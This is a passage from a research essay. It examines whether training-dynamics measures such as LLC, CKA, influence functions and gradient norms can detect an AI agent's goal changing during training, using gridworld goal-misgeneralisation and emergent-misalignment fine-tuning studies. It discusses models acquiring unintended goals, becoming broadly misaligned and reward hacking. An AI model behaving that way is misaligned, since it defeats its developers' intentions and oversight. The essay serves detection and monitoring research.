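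The evidence is noisier than the averages suggest. The paper labels the spreads as sample variances but writes them with the symbol for a standard deviation. If they are standard deviations and the estimates are roughly normal, a randomly chosen phase 3 agent would have a lower LLC than a randomly chosen phase 2b agent about one time in six. The abstract of the paper's first version claims that the LLC detects transitions on states where the policies have identical regret. The revised version drops this claim from its conclusion, and an appendix reports instead that the transition is "frequently visible" as a spike or a sudden change of slope. It adds that estimates on these states vary much more, both within and between seeds, than estimates on the training mix.

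Better sampler settings might reduce the noise, as the researchers suggest, but the revised version already used five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes per checkpoint.

These agents also differ from the one in the corner example because they had trained on episodes with the cheese elsewhere, so they could lower their regret by switching policies. If the cheese is always in the corner, both policies have zero regret and differ only in the LLC term. With the averages in the last column, the free energy formula favours the corner policy by 143 ln n, which grows with the number of episodes n, so an idealised Bayesian learner would keep the corner policy however long it trained.

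If some episodes have the cheese elsewhere, the corner policy has a regret gap δG. The learner then switches when n/ln n reaches δλ/δG, where δλ is the difference in LLC. With δλ ≈ 455, from the training mix, and an assumed δG of 0.1, it switches at about 49,000 episodes. Halving the share of episodes with the cheese elsewhere halves δG and delays the switch to about 105,000. So if gradient descent behaves roughly like the idealised learner, a limited training run could easily end with the simpler, unintended goal. In a typical run that Elliott and colleagues plotted, stopping at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced an agent that preferred the corner.

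A more speculative version of the argument covers agents trained in many environments, where a single strategy of acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each task.

### What the other measures would do

The revised paper also plots the weight norm for 25 agents trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The norm rose steadily from about 70 to 77, so it would not have flagged the move to phase 2b or the move to phase 3. The LLC is also not a linear function of regret. Across the 23 of these agents that went through all three phases, the change in LLC per unit of regret clearly differed between the first transition (phase 1 to 2b) and the second (phase 2b to 3) (p ≈ 0.0001).

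There is no comparable experiment for the remaining measures, but we can work out how they should behave. CKA is the most surprising. An agent that switches to "go to the target" has to represent where the target is. On episodes where the target is always in the corner, that signal has the same value on every input, so CKA removes it when it subtracts each neuron's average before making the comparison.

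Suppose an agent first represents its own row and column, and later also represents the target's row and column, with all four signals independent and equal in size. On episodes with the target always in the corner, CKA between the two checkpoints is 1. On episodes with the target in random cells, it is 2/(√2 · √4), or about 0.71.

| Measure | Target in the corner | Target moved |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | No steps in the gridworld agents | Uses no episodes |
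| Restricted loss | Little change, since both policies score alike | Changes, but someone must decide which action is right |
| Directions needed to reproduce the outputs | May rise if going to the target takes more of them | Probably changes |
| CKA between checkpoints | Barely changes | Falls |
| Turning points in the outputs | Unlikely | Likely |
| POLCA | No change in any example's loss to split up | Changes, with the same need for right answers |
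| LLC | Rises on average, with much noise | Rises clearly, but the estimate uses the reward |

CKA and the turning points can be computed without correct answers, so a developer could run every checkpoint on episodes with the target moved and look for a change without deciding what the agent ought to do. But the developer would first have to think of moving the target. That is easier in a gridworld, where there are few things to move, than for a language model, whose training data contain many things that always occur together and that nobody has listed.

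### Two goals that leave identical traces

The gridworld's two goals differ in complexity, so the LLC might distinguish them. Suppose instead that the corner also contains a lamp in every training episode, and the network receives the lamp's position in the same form as the target's. "Go to the target" and "go to the lamp" are then equally rewarded and equally complex.

A single neuron might compute w₁ × (target signal) + w₂ × (lamp signal). The two signals are always equal in training, so the weights affect the neuron's output only through their sum. The neuron tracks the target at weights (1, 0) and the lamp at (0, 1). The network can move between these two settings along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 without changing any action, reward or activation on any training episode.

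CKA with an earlier checkpoint stays at 1 throughout the slide. The LLC doesn't change either, because the loss has the same shape around every point on the line. POLCA has no change in loss to allocate. The norm of the two weights does change, falling from 1 to 0.71 halfway along and then returning to 1. Weight decay would tend to hold the network near the halfway point, where the neuron responds equally to both objects.

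This neuron is idealised, and real pairs of goals are seldom so evenly matched. But being slightly simpler does not make a goal better or worse, so even a clear fall in the LLC would not show whether the agent had moved towards the goal its designers intended. In the lamp example, the only way to find out which goal the agent has is to put the lamp and the target in different places.

### Skill without a change of goal

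The opposite error is to mistake an improvement in skill for a change of goal. In the gridworld, the LLC rises about 3.5-fold between phases 1 and 2b and about 5.3-fold between phases 2b and 3. Only the second rise corresponds to a change of goal, from the corner to the target. In both phases 1 and 2b, the agent drifts or runs towards the corner, and it mainly learns to stop wasting moves. Someone with only the LLC curve would see two steps of the same kind.

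The LLC also falls gradually during the second halves of phases 2 and 3, while the policy hardly changes. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to training settling on simpler representations of the same policy. So a single curve reflects a gain in skill, a change of goal and a simplification that affects neither, and we can't tell them apart from its shape.

### Finding the examples behind a transition

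We can learn what changed without naming candidates by finding which training examples the transition affected most. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change the model's loss on another. The paper uses a Bayesian version that samples model weights near a checkpoint, as LLC estimation does, and estimates influence as the negative covariance of the two examples' losses across the samples.

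At a transition, some of the sampled weights belong to the old solution and some to the new one. If a share p belongs to the old solution, the covariance gains an extra term

p(1 − p) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ,

where Δᵢ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example i, and Δⱼ is the same for example j. The term is largest when p is one half, and for the examples on which the solutions disagree most. Suppose that two gridworld episodes with the cheese away from the corner each have a loss of 3 under the corner policy and 0 under the target policy. At p = 0.5 the extra term for this pair is 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.81. For any episode with the cheese in the corner it is zero. A developer who read through the episodes with the largest peaks could probably guess what had changed.

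Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a small linear network that learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but interfered later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining with one example left out at a time gave a similar pattern. Removing an example only around its peak influence raised the loss more than removing it at other times, which is good evidence that the peaks reflect something real about learning. In language models, influence changed abruptly for tokens such as delimiters at stages researchers already knew about.

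The method fails in the corner example. If the cheese is always in the corner, Δ is zero for every training episode and there is no peak. Influence can reveal what changed in a transition only if some training example distinguishes the old solution from the new one.

### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a change of goal that researchers can produce on demand in a language model. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a narrow task) on insecure code made a model behave badly on questions unrelated to code. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls the abruptness of such changes an established empirical phenomenon. It cites Turner and colleagues, who found that the directions responsible for misalignment formed in a narrow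 window of training steps, and Soligo and colleagues, who found that models misaligned in different ways converged on similar directions. The paper also predicts that bad behaviour will appear some time after a peak in the gradient norm (the length of the gradient).

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce and extend the pattern. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, on 6,000 finance questions, each paired with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In the simplest setting, they added a single rank-1 component, so one pair of vectors described the whole change to the model.

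They tracked the gradient norm and a measure, taken from Turner and colleagues, of how sharply the added vector turns. Both can be computed without naming a trait. The second is the cosine of the angle between v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t), where v(t) is the vector at step t. A vector moving in a straight line gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1. The formula uses the position five steps later, so any warning from it comes at least five steps late.

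Rao and colleagues did have to name misalignment in order to measure it. At intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A standard benchmark of harmful requests gave no strong signal, because emergent misalignment mostly produces harmful answers to harmless questions. So a measure designed for a named trait can still miss the change if the trait is slightly misidentified.

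The model became misaligned on risky answers, but the unnamed signals followed this poorly. The vector turned sharply at about step 200 of the first risky phase but not in the later phases. The gradient norm peaked near step 200, which the researchers consider spurious, and jumped at about steps 700 and 1,400, where the training data switched. It had no other clear peak. The mismatch is clearest when the model returned to safe answers, because its misalignment rate dropped within about 40 examples, or five steps, but the vector did not turn. The window of five steps either side may be too wide to detect such a fast change. The final risky phase is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because the model stayed aligned there in the runs on the original data.

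That last result arose partly because the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and further training on risky answers could make the recovered model misaligned again. These results come from one model and mostly one dataset, but they are a good reason not to call the transition established yet.

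### Persona vectors start from a named trait

Persona vectors start from a trait that developers can already describe. A procedure extracts a direction in the model's activations from a plain-language description of the trait, and developers can use that direction to track it. According to Barez and colleagues, they can also push the activations along the direction during fine-tuning, which limits how much of the trait the model acquires. Before fine-tuning, they can project the training data onto the direction to find datasets or single examples likely to induce the trait.

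This is far more useful than an unexplained step in a curve, provided that someone has named the right trait. A developer who suspected that the agent liked corners could look for a corner direction and follow it through training, but one who worried only about speed or caution would follow the wrong directions and might see no change in them. The LLC, the gradient norm and the rotation of a LoRA vector can be measured without guessing a trait, but they show only when a change happened and how large it was.

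Sparse autoencoders are an intermediate option. Researchers have used them to find features connected with misaligned "personas", and Barez and colleagues report that such features predict whether a fine-tuned model will become broadly misaligned. An autoencoder can find a feature that nobody has described in advance, but researchers still have to work out which features matter, and so far they have done this by comparing them with known cases of misalignment.

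A sensible approach would use unnamed measures to choose which checkpoints to examine, then compare the checkpoints on either side of each flagged transition using persona vectors, influence and unusual inputs. This takes less work than examining every checkpoint closely, but it misses any change of goal that the unnamed measures don't flag.

### Why hindsight is not enough

Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all early-warning evidence is retrospective, including the evidence for the LLC, and that nobody has yet shown the LLC can predict a transition before it happens. The gridworld study is retrospective in this sense, because the researchers knew the phases and chose runs that showed them before looking at the LLC.

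Some methods do forecast how a model will behave, and Barez and colleagues list several. Developers can estimate from smaller or partly trained models whether a model will memorise a given text. A fitted law predicts whether a capability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times more compute. For models trained on human feedback, a score built from signals such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of outputs predicts future reward hacking (earning high rewards while real quality falls). Its area under the curve is 0.82, meaning that it ranks a case that leads to reward hacking above one that doesn't about 82% of the time. All of these methods predict outcomes that someone had defined in advance, so they don't test whether an unnamed measure can give warning of an unnamed goal.

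### Checks to run, in order

Blind trials come first because they test the main claim, that a measure can reveal a change of goal. One team trains gridworld agents, some of which switch from corner to target, and gives another team only the curves of each measure on corner-only episodes. The second team states whether each agent's goal changed, and when. With 20 agents split evenly at random, guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The set should include agents that gain skill without changing goal, and pairs like the target and the lamp, to find out which errors a measure makes. A language-model version could plant a trait by fine-tuning on risky advice and compare it with fine-tuning on safe advice of the same length, since otherwise the second team might succeed by detecting longer answers.

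Measuring the false-alarm rate requires quiet runs, in which nothing relevant changes. The LLC drifted downwards in agents whose policies were stable, and the gradient norm jumped when the data changed, so a rule should be tested in both situations. A rule that raises no false alarm in 25 quiet runs could still have a true rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 quiet runs without an alarm.

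Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than real ones when changes of goal are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 100 involves a change of goal, and that a measure detects 80% of these changes but also flags 5% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs, it flags 8 with a real change and about 50 without one, so only about 14% of its flags are real.

The whole test is then worth repeating over many seeds. Capabilities generally emerge at similar points in repeated runs, but Barez and colleagues note that some runs differ substantially. In the gridworld, 23 of 25 agents at one setting went through all three phases, and a few entered an unusual phase in which they behaved optimally in only half of the room. Three seeds, a common number, are too few to estimate frequency well, because a pattern that appears in all three runs could still, at 95% confidence, occur in as few as 37% of runs.

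**Intervening on the flagged structure** tests whether it matters. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) is a good example. The researchers trained BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads come to focus on words grammatically connected to the current one, as "builds" is to "nests" in "builds nests". The researchers measured this structure by how often attention picked out a word's correct grammatical partner. It appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Shortly afterwards, accuracy jumped on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones.

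To test whether the structure was necessary, they added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss on missing words | General language tasks (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
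| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure lowered the grammar score. General damage to the model probably does not explain the drop, because promoting the structure hurt the loss and the general tasks even more but left grammar untouched. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. That is a little strong, since the model still scored 0.67 with the structure suppressed, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

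Suppressing the structure also made the loss drop earlier, at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the structure had been delaying a competing strategy. Observation alone could not have shown this. Suppression that lasted well past that point blocked the structure permanently, and the worst time to lift it was during the competing strategy's own transition. Across seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with the model's abilities, so someone relying only on observation might have dismissed the structure.

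In the gridworld, the equivalent would be to find the component that changed at the flagged step, for instance with a weight-refined LLC, and freeze it at its earlier value while training continues. If the agent still learns to follow the cheese when someone moves it, the flagged component did not cause the change of goal. If no component is obvious, researchers could remove the episodes with the largest influence peaks during the flagged window and check whether the goal still changes.

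Finally, researchers should fix the thresholds before the run. Chen and colleagues date each onset by the largest second difference. This rule returns a point for every curve, yet they mark no onset for the suppressed models because none was clear. That judgement is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the curves. The gridworld rule for recognising phases has a similar weakness, because the researchers chose its cutoff to separate two phases they already knew. Researchers should choose the spacing, smoothing and threshold on one set of seeds and test on another.

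The test also needs a simple baseline to beat. In the revised gridworld paper, the number of training steps that an agent takes to get from phase 1 to phase 2b is close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

which gives about 990 steps for α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The fit explains 99.3% of the variance, with a worst error of about 9%, and it uses nothing from inside the network. Any measure that claims to give early warning of this transition should do better than two numbers from the training settings. The formula exists only because the researchers had already trained many such agents, and a developer training a new kind of system would have no earlier runs to fit it to.
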